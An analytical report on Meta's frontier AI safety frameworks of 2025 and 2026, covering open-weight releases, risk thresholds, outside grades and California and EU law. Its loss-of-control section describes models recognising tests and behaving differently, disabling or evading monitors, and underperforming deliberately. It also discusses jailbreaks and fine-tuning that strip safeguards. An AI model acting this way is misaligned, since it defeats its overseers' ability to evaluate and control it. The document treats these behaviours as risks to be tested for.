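The framework's glossary defines a model as uniquely enabling a threat scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival published the weights of an equally capable model while Meta's coding model was on hold, attackers could use the rival's model instead, and Meta's would no longer meet that definition.

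This test measures marginal risk, which is the chance that an attack succeeds if Meta releases the model minus the chance that it succeeds if Meta does not. Suppose a group has a 5 per cent chance of success with existing tools and a 25 per cent chance with Meta's model. The marginal risk is 20 percentage points. If a rival then releases an equally capable model, the group has a 25 per cent chance either way, and the marginal risk falls to about zero. The same Meta model therefore fails the test before the rival's release and passes it afterwards.

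The framework makes the same kind of comparison elsewhere. An outcome is in scope only if existing tools cannot already produce it, and Meta says it may remove outcomes that stop meeting this condition. The framework also defines an uplift study as one in which the control group can use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". In the Llama 3.1 studies, the control group had only the internet. If existing models help with the task, giving the control group access to them makes a new model look less dangerous.

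A good argument for judging models this way is that if an attacker can already download an equivalent, withholding Meta's version protects hardly anyone and denies everyone else its benefits. Stelling and colleagues also cite the Frontier Model Forum's point that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The main problem is that the baseline moves. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the standard for every company that measures itself against competitors. Small steps can also move the baseline. If five developers each add 4 percentage points to the attackers' chance of success, one after another, the total rises from 5 to 25 per cent, and each developer can say that its release made little difference. A company's earlier releases can also count as part of the baseline.

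Other companies also used such comparisons. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when deciding which safeguards were adequate, and Google DeepMind assessed its thresholds relative to widely available models. Anthropic treated the comparison as an exception that might justify weaker safeguards, whereas Meta built it into its definition of critical risk.

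Meta's explanation of the test also contains a mistake. Meta wrote that if a model does not uniquely enable an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, that part "is still a barrier". That follows if the model cannot do the task, but not if both it and another model can, because then the barrier has already gone.

The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still count as "unique" if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. The glossary mostly answers the question about other models, but it leaves two important cases open:

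- Meta does not specify whether a rival's hosted model belongs in the baseline. An attacker may be unable to use such a model if its developer blocks dangerous requests, so counting it would understate the risk of publishing equally capable weights.
- A model might enable a scenario that another model also enables, but make it much cheaper. It would not be critical, because it is not unique. Read literally, it would not be high either, because that category excludes models that enable a scenario. Meta would presumably treat it as high, but the text does not settle the matter.

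The Center's complaint that a model also had to have all of the enabling capabilities before it met a threshold is only partly right. Meta did use the full set to decide when to test for a complete scenario, but a model could also reach the high threshold by improving performance on key tasks. The more realistic worry is that Meta might never study a model with only some of the capabilities closely enough to find such an improvement.

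### Open release and who decides

Meta wrote in the framework that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". It argued that publishing weights shows people how a model works and lets outsiders assess its capabilities, which improves Meta's own evaluations. The accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), also made a political case, saying that open-source AI creates competition and was "not optional" if America was to keep its technological lead.

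For any model below the critical threshold, Meta would weigh these benefits as well as the risks when deciding how to develop and release it. It had no formula for this and acknowledged that some of its judgement would be subjective. Since the framework also forbids the release of high-risk models, benefits should matter only in choosing how to release a moderate-risk one. In practice, they could also affect whether Meta's leaders regard a borderline uplift as significant.

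The framework's main text does not mention that a developer cannot recall published weights, which is a serious omission in a document about release decisions. Meta promised to observe models after deployment and said it might re-evaluate some of them under later versions of the framework. If a model did badly, Meta could withdraw a hosted version, but not copies that people had already downloaded. Two of the safeguards it listed, misuse filtering and blocking access from certain places, also work best while Meta controls the service. Meta said that finding better ways to monitor open models after release needed further research, which suggests that it did not yet have good ones.

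The product and research teams would review the residual risk, with other specialists as needed. "A leadership team" would then make the final decision to approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta did not name the leaders or give its board a role, and it promised to involve outside experts only where appropriate. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 0 per cent for internal audit and 10 per cent for external audit. The people who decided whether a model was too dangerous therefore worked for the company that would benefit from releasing it, and the framework did not require anyone independent to check their reasoning.

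### Published ratings for Llama 4 and Code World Model

Llama 4 came out two months after the framework. Its model card, which NVIDIA reproduces on the page *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, describes tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and some of its wording resembles the framework's. According to the card, Meta investigated whether Llama 4 could "enable catastrophic threat scenario outcomes" and tried the same cyber challenges on peer models. But the card gives no scores for these tests and does not assign the model to a threshold.

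Meta does not appear to have published a threshold result for Llama 4 anywhere else. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It told Meta to publish its evaluations in future model cards. If Meta did apply the framework to Llama 4, the release implies a rating of moderate, but outsiders have no results to check that rating against.

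Meta was more open about Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model whose weights it published for research. The technical paper, *CWM* (2025), discloses a moderate rating, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the evidence for it. Meta compared the model with three that anyone could already download: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

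In the main cyber tests, each of the four models had ten attempts at every task. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 public hacking challenges, while the other three solved 7 to 11. It also solved 1 of 12 private challenges that required exploiting flaws in compiled programs, and the others solved 1 or 2. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta found that Code World Model performed no better than the others on chemical and biological tests.

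Meta concluded that release was unlikely to increase these risks meaningfully "beyond the current ecosystem baseline". This is a judgment of marginal risk, and the baseline included a Meta model with no published rating of its own. The conclusion also has some support apart from the comparison, because a model that cannot take over a single practice machine, even with hints, is probably a long way from compromising a well-defended company by itself.

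The tests also had gaps. Meta designed them around Cyber 1, Cyber 2, CB 1 and CB 2, a set that leaves out large-scale fraud and new biological weapons. They did not include a realistic corporate network, although Cyber 1 is about attacking one. As with Llama 3.1, Meta described no test of a version fine-tuned for harmful use. This time it explained that it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend for open weights, since one expert can pass an altered copy to everyone else. Meta acknowledged that testing such fine-tuned versions would be valuable and said it intended to explore this in future.

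### Outside grades

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed assessment of the framework. They scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta's overall score of 21 per cent was the fourth highest, behind Anthropic (34 per cent), OpenAI (33 per cent) and the Emirati company G42 (24 per cent). The median was 18 per cent.

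Meta's scores varied by subject:

- 27 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, just behind OpenAI's 28 per cent;
- 23 per cent for identifying risks;
- 20 per cent for treating them, which covers security and safeguards;
- 15 per cent for governance, below the median of 20 per cent.

The study praised Meta for publishing concrete threat scenarios, describing the outcomes it would not tolerate and committing clearly to stop development if safeguards failed. It criticised Meta for not involving outsiders, omitting loss of control and using the phrase "uniquely enable" in the commitment to stop. These points are more informative than the overall percentage, and readers can check them against Meta's text.

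The percentages depend partly on the graders' judgement. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), using SaferAI's analysis, gave Meta 33 per cent for risk identification, the highest of five companies. SaferAI's later study gave it 23 per cent, although Meta had not yet replaced the framework. Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, so a company could score well and still ignore its own rules. They report that AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. The evaluation organisation METR compared the same twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) but did not score them.

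The Future of Life Institute's index uses a panel of experts to give companies letter grades for their conduct as well as their written policies. The institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), published before Meta had a framework, gave the company an F both overall and for safety frameworks. In July 2025 the institute raised these grades to a D overall and a D+ for frameworks, the same framework grade as Google DeepMind and xAI. Publishing its framework thus helped Meta's standing, but the company received only a D for risk assessment, which concerns the tests a company carries out.

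The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) still placed Meta in the lower group of companies, whose largest gaps included risk assessment and safety frameworks. Fortune (2025) listed Meta sixth of eight. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to these grades. After replacing the framework, Meta rose to fourth in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

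## Why Meta moved away from releasing everything, April 2025 to April 2026

Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026, although it had published those of its main language models until then. Meta and unnamed sources gave both safety and commercial reasons for the change, but the evidence for the commercial reasons is stronger. Members of Meta's new AI lab were discussing a closed model by July 2025, before they had built a model they could test for safety. A safety finding may still have influenced the later decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights.

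### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta launched Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in April 2025. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI wrote that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks. He also cited a high score for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

That version differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The standard Maverick ranked 32nd on the site, according to The Decoder (2025), although the gaps between models were often tiny. Developers also complained that Llama 4 was worse at coding than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. VentureBeat reported that Meta blamed bugs for the mixed results.

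Meta had also previewed Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model that was still in training, but never publicly committed to a release date. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release from June to "fall or later" (recounted in Nusca, 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model* reported that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance to justify a public release.

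Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, blamed Behemoth's weakness on several technical mistakes. To save memory, Meta had divided long texts into fixed blocks, and in most of the network the start of each block had no access to the text before it. They believed this damaged the model's ability to reason at length. Meta also changed how the model assigned work to its expert networks partway through training, and switched to a new collection of web data that it struggled to clean. This account is partly informed guesswork, but it agrees with news reports that Behemoth performed poorly. None of those reports suggested that Meta withheld the model because it was dangerous.

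### A new lab, a letter and a closed model

Meta responded in June 2025 by paying $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. On 30 June Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang Meta's first chief AI officer, according to *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025). ("Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people in almost every field.) A Meta executive later told Big Technology that the "pretty public disappointment" of Llama 4 had led Zuckerberg to treat AI as the foundation of the company rather than one bet among many.

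The new leaders questioned Meta's open approach almost immediately. In early July, Wang and a few other senior members of the lab discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model, two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times, as summarised in Investing.com's *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025). The technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that, according to the newspaper, Meta was still debating the idea.

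On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on Meta's website. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name a dangerous capability, a test or a model. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took the letter as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its openness.

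Zuckerberg gave investors a fuller explanation the same day. An analyst from JPMorgan asked whether his thinking on open source had changed as Meta sought greater returns on its spending. According to the transcript from Meta (2025), he replied that his thinking had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had never released everything and that he expected the company to keep sharing leading open models. He then gave two reasons for holding some back. Some models were becoming too big for many outsiders to use, so sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors". Meta would also have to take a new set of safety concerns seriously as it approached superintelligence. He thus presented the commercial reason as a current concern and the safety reason as mostly about future models.

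Meta's next model was code-named Avocado. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Meta might launch Avocado as a closed model, which it could control tightly and sell access to. Those people also said that support for openness inside Meta had faded after Llama 4's disappointing performance, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado, a closed model*.

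In January 2026, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the new lab had delivered its first important models internally that month, according to LexisNexis' *Meta’s new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*. In March, the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed a model code-named Avocado until at least May, according to LexisNexis' *Meta delays rollout of new AI model code-named ‘Avocado’*. But Meta launched the model in April, as Muse Spark.

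### Testing the safety explanation

The best evidence that safety mattered came after the launch. In June 2026 Wang told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk". Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy didn’t work*, which quoted him, said that this was why the model stayed proprietary. That is plausible, because Meta's February 2025 framework prohibited releasing any model whose risk remained high. But the quoted words describe a test result, and the link to the closed release comes from Telecomlive's paraphrase.

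Meta therefore did eventually name a dangerous capability, which it had not done in the July 2025 letter, in Zuckerberg's answer to the analyst or in its newsroom announcement of Muse Spark. Axios' sources did not name one either. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes Meta's tests for chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so outsiders have more to check than they had for Llama 4.

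The timing is harder to reconcile with safety as the original motive. When Wang and his colleagues discussed a closed model in July 2025, their lab was less than two weeks old, so no finding from Muse Spark's training could have prompted the discussion. Behemoth is also an unlikely cause, because it barely improved on its predecessors and would probably not have been much more dangerous.

The order of events is less clear by December, because Avocado was already in training and Meta could have found the biological risk before Bloomberg's report appeared. Tight control over a model also helps with both safety and sales. But Bloomberg's sources connected the closed launch with selling access, and Bloomberg called Avocado a "make-money" model in its headline.

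The April 2026 plan also suggests a commercial motive. According to Axios' sources, the safety check applied to the versions Meta wanted to open, while some of the largest models would stay proprietary anyway. If safety were the only concern, Meta could have tested a large model first and opened it if it passed. But size is a rough guide to both danger and commercial value, so Meta might withhold the same models for either reason. Its motive would be clearer if it kept a large model closed after finding it low-risk, or withheld a small one because of a published risk rating.

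Judging by these dates, Meta probably stopped treating openness as its default for commercial reasons, then found a safety problem that gave it a separate reason not to publish Muse Spark's weights.

### Competition, revenue and cost

Competitive advantage is the best-supported commercial motive, because Zuckerberg stated it himself on the July 2025 call. This was a change from July 2024, when he had argued that releasing Llama would do Meta little harm. His position probably changed partly because Meta had lost its lead. Patel and colleagues wrote that the company's "real wake-up call" came when DeepSeek overtook it in open-weight models. Openness had helped make Llama a standard choice for developers, but that benefit shrank once they could download a better model from another company.

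More specifically, Meta may have been concerned that rivals had built on Llama. DeepSeek used Llama as the base for some smaller versions of R1, which Meta's licence allowed, but it trained its main models, V3 and R1, itself. The TechRepublic article *Mark Zuckerberg* therefore overstates the case in claiming that Meta's openness backfired financially when DeepSeek released cheaper and more advanced models based on Llama. Zuckerberg's remark about helping competitors fits this concern, but he did not mention DeepSeek or any other company in that answer.

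Meta benefited from the same practice. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg's sources said the Avocado team was using several outside models in training, including one from Google. Meta could therefore learn from other companies' models while keeping its own weights private.

The evidence that revenue was a motive comes mostly from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. A company that sells access through an API has a good reason to withhold weights, because other hosting firms could use them to offer the same model for less. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument also depended on Meta not selling access, so it would no longer hold if Meta did. But Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said on the July 2025 call that Meta did not expect meaningful revenue from its generative AI work in 2025 or 2026. Revenue is therefore more convincing as a long-term aim than as an explanation for the launch of Muse Spark, which was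 free for consumers.

Cost by itself is the weakest of the commercial motives. In July 2025 Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. By January 2026 it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in the new year, according to LexisNexis. These totals also cover the computers behind Meta's advertising and social networks, not just model training. Once Meta has paid to train a model, publishing the weights adds almost nothing to the cost. High spending matters mainly because it increases the pressure to earn a return. The JPMorgan analyst made that connection in his question, but Zuckerberg did not cite cost as a reason to withhold models. Meta even said that with Muse Spark it could match Maverick's abilities using less than a tenth of the training computation, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company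 DeepLearning.AI.

### Wang's case for openness and the first reactions

Meta had reasons other than commercial pressure for planning to open some models. Axios reported that Wang wanted to widen access to the latest AI and give developers an open model made in the United States. He saw OpenAI and Anthropic as increasingly focused on governments and businesses, while Meta wanted to reach as many consumers as possible worldwide. Meta also argued that it reached more people than its rivals because it built AI into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram.

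Only the first half of this argument requires open weights. Developers need to download an American model to run and alter it themselves, but people who chat with Meta AI in WhatsApp don't directly benefit from public weights. Wide consumer distribution is at least as good a reason to offer a free hosted model, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

In *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, Siegler doubted that the plan amounted to much. He thought the word "eventually" was "doing a lot of work" and expected Meta to copy Google and OpenAI, which kept their best models closed and later released smaller, less capable open ones. He pointed out that these releases already gave developers American open models to use. He called safety a "blanket" rationale for protecting important work, but accepted that it was at least partly legitimate. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed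 AI Models* also raised the possibility that most of Meta's models would end up closed.

Developers had more at stake than Siegler, who is a commentator. Many had built projects on Llama, and the closed launch of Muse Spark worried them, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta also did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. A developer planning a product in April 2026 could not tell whether an open version would arrive in weeks or years, or how much weaker it would be. Meta did release open-weight Muse models later that year. By August, Zuckerberg was again arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, Fortune (2026) reported.

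Axios interpreted the plan as a hedge in which Meta would open enough models to win over developers and influence the tools they used, while keeping closed the models that gave it the greatest advantage. This interpretation explains both halves of the plan better than any single motive does, and it fits what Zuckerberg had told investors nine months earlier.

### Alibaba's similar choice

Axios compared Meta with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the widely used Qwen models. On 2 April 2026 Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen3.6-Plus, as a hosted model. It was the company's third proprietary model that week, according to Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026). CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026) linked the closed releases to Alibaba's effort to make more profit from AI.

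Axios called this a reversal of Alibaba's open-source strategy, which slightly overstates the change. Alibaba had already kept its largest "Max" models closed in 2025, and it continued to release smaller ones. On 17 April, according to noze's *Qwen3.6*, it published the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. Developers waited 15 days for an open model in the new family. Alibaba also has a more direct reason than Meta to keep its best models hosted, because its large cloud business already sells access to them.

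## What the April 2026 framework changed, and what the law requires

Meta replaced its 2025 framework on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark and two days after Axios reported the plan for partly open models. The new version lets Meta release a model it has rated high-risk if safeguards first reduce the risk to moderate. That reduction is harder to achieve when the weights are public, because Meta has to consider attackers who retrain the model. The review is no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU imposes safety duties on the most capable models whether or not their weights are public. But neither law sets a fixed level of risk above which a developer must keep its weights private.

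### The two frameworks compared

Meta renamed the document the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and dated it 7 April. The main differences are as follows.

| Subject | Framework of February 2025 | Framework of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Models covered | Models that exceed (in one passage, "match or exceed") the most advanced ones | Models likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones; models at least as advanced as one Meta has found dangerous without safeguards; models trained with at least 10^26 operations |
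| High risk | Gives "significant uplift" but does not enable a full threat scenario. "Do not release" | Could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical risk | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. "Stop development" | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. "Develop with Mitigations" |
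| Testing and safeguards | Meta assesses the risk left after safeguards, but does not clearly separate this from the rating | Meta rates the model before safeguards, tests the safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk |
| Approval | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Security of weights | High: access for a core research team. Critical: access for a small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" at both levels, with no stated limit on who has access |
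| Public reports | A general plan to share model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed |

Meta left one relevant change off its list. In the new framework, Meta still praises the transparency that comes from sharing weights, but it no longer says, as it did in 2025, that it intends to keep releasing models openly. This fits the April plan, in which openness was an option for some models and not the default.

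### A baseline without other AI models

The most important change for open releases is probably that Meta replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard with "substantially contribute," which it defines as being "a material factor" in an outcome. Under the old standard, a model could stop being critical because a rival had released an equally capable one. A rival's release matters much less under the new standard, since a model can be a material factor in an attack even if the attacker could have used another model.

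Meta also changed the baseline it uses to decide which catastrophic outcomes are in scope. The baseline used to be existing tools, which could include other companies' AI. It is now existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta made a similar change to its cyber scenarios, which used to compare the cost of an AI-assisted attack with black-market prices and now compare it with the cost in a world without frontier AI.

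In the earlier example, a group's chance of success rises from 5 to 25 per cent with either Meta's model or a rival's. If the baseline excludes AI, Meta's release adds 20 percentage points, however many similar models are already available. Several companies can therefore no longer raise the risk in small steps while each claims to have made little difference.

Meta kept parts of the old comparison. Part of the definition of critical risk still uses the phrase "uniquely enable", and the glossary still describes an uplift study as one in which the control group can use "existing AI models". If Meta relied on such a study to decide whether its model contributed substantially to an attack, rivals' models would again be part of the baseline. The framework does not explain how to reconcile the old and new approaches.

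The new standard may also clarify what Axios' sources meant by no "new levels of safety risk". It requires the model's remaining risk to be moderate or lower, regardless of what other models people can download. The timing makes it likely that the sources had this review in mind, but the framework does not use their phrase. It also does not discuss withholding components as a safeguard, so it does not explain the "pieces" that Meta planned to keep proprietary.

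The wider definition of a frontier model closes the loophole for Meta models that trail the competition, but it leaves another for open versions. Suppose Meta rates a hosted model high risk and makes a smaller, open model from it. The smaller model would probably be less capable than Meta's existing models and less advanced than the hosted one. If it also took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the framework, read literally, would not cover it, even if it was only slightly weaker than the hosted model. Meta could still choose to review it.

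### Pass marks and loss of control

Unlike the 2025 framework, the new one contains several numerical limits.

For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges, each with one target and few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower and can stop testing. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and will not deploy the model until harder tests are complete. The rating stays high if the model can, for example, break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or produce a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Meta would probably have stopped testing Code World Model, which solved 10 of 40 public challenges in 2025, after the first stage.

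The biological section sets a pass mark for safeguards using BioTIER, a set of test requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. A model above the moderate threshold must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under each of a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could therefore pass even if an attack obtained unsafe answers to 60 per cent of requests. That might be tolerable for a hosted model, since Meta could notice the attack and block the account, but it is a weak standard for a model that people run privately. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them where a model's capabilities or deployment increase the risk.

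Loss of control, the new risk area, covers situations in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. Meta does not try to list the disasters that might follow. It looks instead for the failure of two controls:

- Testing before deployment could fail if a model recognised a test and behaved differently, or if AI accelerated research so much that new abilities appeared faster than Meta could evaluate them.
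- Monitoring during operation could fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

A model moves on to harder tests if it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, deliberately perform differently under evaluation, or pursue a second, conflicting task without doing much worse at its main one. Meta then looks at the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Its example limits are a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 per cent on the Agent Misalignment test. The second limit is lenient if the score is a rate of misbehaviour, as the test's name suggests.

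Meta writes that loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company. But if Meta publishes a model's weights, it gives up its own monitoring, one of the two controls. The people who run the copies would have to monitor them instead.

### How a high-risk model could be released

In practice, the new framework changes the treatment of high-risk models less than Meta's list of changes suggests. The list shows a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but the 2025 framework also called for reducing a high risk to moderate, so a high rating blocked release only until Meta had found adequate safeguards. The new framework makes this route explicit. Meta now rates the model before safeguards and separately assesses whether the protected version is safe enough to deploy.

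Suppose Meta wants to publish the weights of a model with extensive knowledge of dangerous biology. It would first test a version without safeguards. Because the release would be open, it would also train that version further on relevant material to find the upper limit of its abilities. If the result could substantially contribute to an attack, Meta would rate the model high risk. It would then add safeguards and assess them against attackers who can retrain the model. Meta could publish the weights only if the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

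Refusals that disappear after a little fine-tuning should not be enough, so Meta would probably have to make a less capable version for public release or keep the model hosted. But the framework sets no threshold for how well safeguards must withstand fine-tuning. The BioTIER figures apply to "typical adversarial attacks", and Meta does not specify whether these include retraining. Outsiders can't tell from the text how resistant to fine-tuning an open model's safeguards must be.

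The rules for critical models changed in much the same way. "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations", but Meta still promises to continue development only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. It also acknowledges that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which implies a pause. The clearest loosening is that Meta no longer promises to restrict access to a critical model's weights to a small number of experts. The framework still lets cost limit the security of such a model.

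### The same limit, with different tests

In its announcement, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company wrote that its standards apply to all frontier deployments, "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models". This is accurate for the main limit, since the remaining risk must be moderate or lower in each case. The tests are different:

- For a hosted model, Meta considers attackers who can only send it requests, including with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals).
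- For an open-weight model, or a hosted one that customers can fine-tune, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training.

In the cyber tests, Meta likewise gives a hosted model extra tools and supporting software, and for an open release it also fine-tunes the model to bring out its hacking abilities. This is a sensible way to apply one standard to both kinds of release. It should also fill a gap in Meta's earlier reviews of Llama 3.1 and Code World Model, which did not describe tests of versions fine-tuned for harm.

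The announcement is less accurate about procedure. Meta notes in the framework's glossary that some requirements do not apply to every type of deployment. For example, a trial on a small percentage of users may need only a preliminary assessment, with the full report left until the wider release.

Meta considers that people can alter public weights, but it never discusses its inability to recall those weights. This weakens its new promise to update a preparedness report after a major incident, because with an open model, Meta could use the update to warn people but could not repair their copies.

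Permanence also matters because Meta tests a model with the tools available at the time, but people can combine old weights with better tools years later. A framework that treated release as irreversible might require a larger safety margin for open models, or a period of hosted use first. Meta requires neither, but it does promise to update a model's preparedness report when the model moves from closed to open, which would at least give outsiders a new assessment.

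### Who approves a release

Meta now names the positions responsible for these decisions. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the initial rating. One passage allows either of them to approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The difference matters because the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, supervises the director.

Named positions make it easier to hold someone responsible, but they do not make the review independent. Wang runs the lab that builds the models and, according to Axios, wanted to open some of them. Meta's board generally oversees compliance, and another internal team periodically reviews risk management, but neither has to approve a release. Meta still involves outside experts only "where appropriate". Meta has largely dealt with two of the main criticisms that Stelling and colleagues made of the 2025 framework,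 the "uniquely enable" wording and the omission of loss of control, but not with the lack of outsiders.

Meta was also developing a way for employees to report breaches, anonymously if they wished, with protection against retaliation. All reports would go to the internal governance team, Wang and the director, including any accusing Wang of approving a dangerous release.

The preparedness reports are the best check available to outsiders. Meta promises to include the risk ratings, the test results, the safeguards, the reasons for deployment and the access it gave to external evaluators. It may remove trade secrets but will explain why as far as it can. Such a report would have answered many of the questions Meta left open about Llama 4.

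### California's SB 53

Several of Meta's new promises closely match requirements in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law firm expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

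The act's text, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and had annual revenue above $500 million together with their affiliates. Meta's revenue is far above that. A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it at least once a year;
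- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from its own internal use of frontier models;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

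These rules apply to open weights as well as hosted models, because "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying. California's deadline for the report is firmer than Meta's promise to publish "in a timely manner".

Meta appears to have written parts of its framework with the law in mind. The framework and the law both use a threshold of 10^26 operations and provide for annual reviews, justified changes and reports on internal use. Other parts of the framework, such as the specific pass marks and the fine-tuning tests for open releases, go further than the law requires.

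California can now penalise Meta for violating its own published framework, including the rule Meta chose that a high-risk model needs safeguards before deployment. The law lets Meta set its own thresholds and choose its safeguards, and does not require an official to approve a release. Meta must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it does not have to let them decide anything.

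Meta can still change the rules. To replace "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", it had to publish the change and justify it, but it didn't need permission. Its change log describes the changes but gives almost no reasons for them, and the announcement simply presents the revision as more rigorous.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Meta planned to spend at least $115 billion on capital projects in 2026, so the fine alone is unlikely to influence a release. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more, because a lawsuit could reveal differences between what Meta published and what it knew. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

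SB 53 also considers marginal risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a largely autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model that evades control. The definition excludes information already available in a similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Meta's new baseline takes a similar approach.

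Smaller open models may fall outside California's SB 53. The law adds later fine-tuning to the computation used for the original model, but it does not specify how to count computation for a small model trained on a larger one's answers. If only the small model's own training counts, Meta could publish its weights without the report the law requires for a frontier model.

### Europe's exemption for open-source models

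The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats most models that can generate language or images as "general-purpose" if their training took more than 10^23 operations. Under Article 53, the main duties of their providers are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

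Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a European representative. The copyright policy and the data summary are still required because an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on the act.

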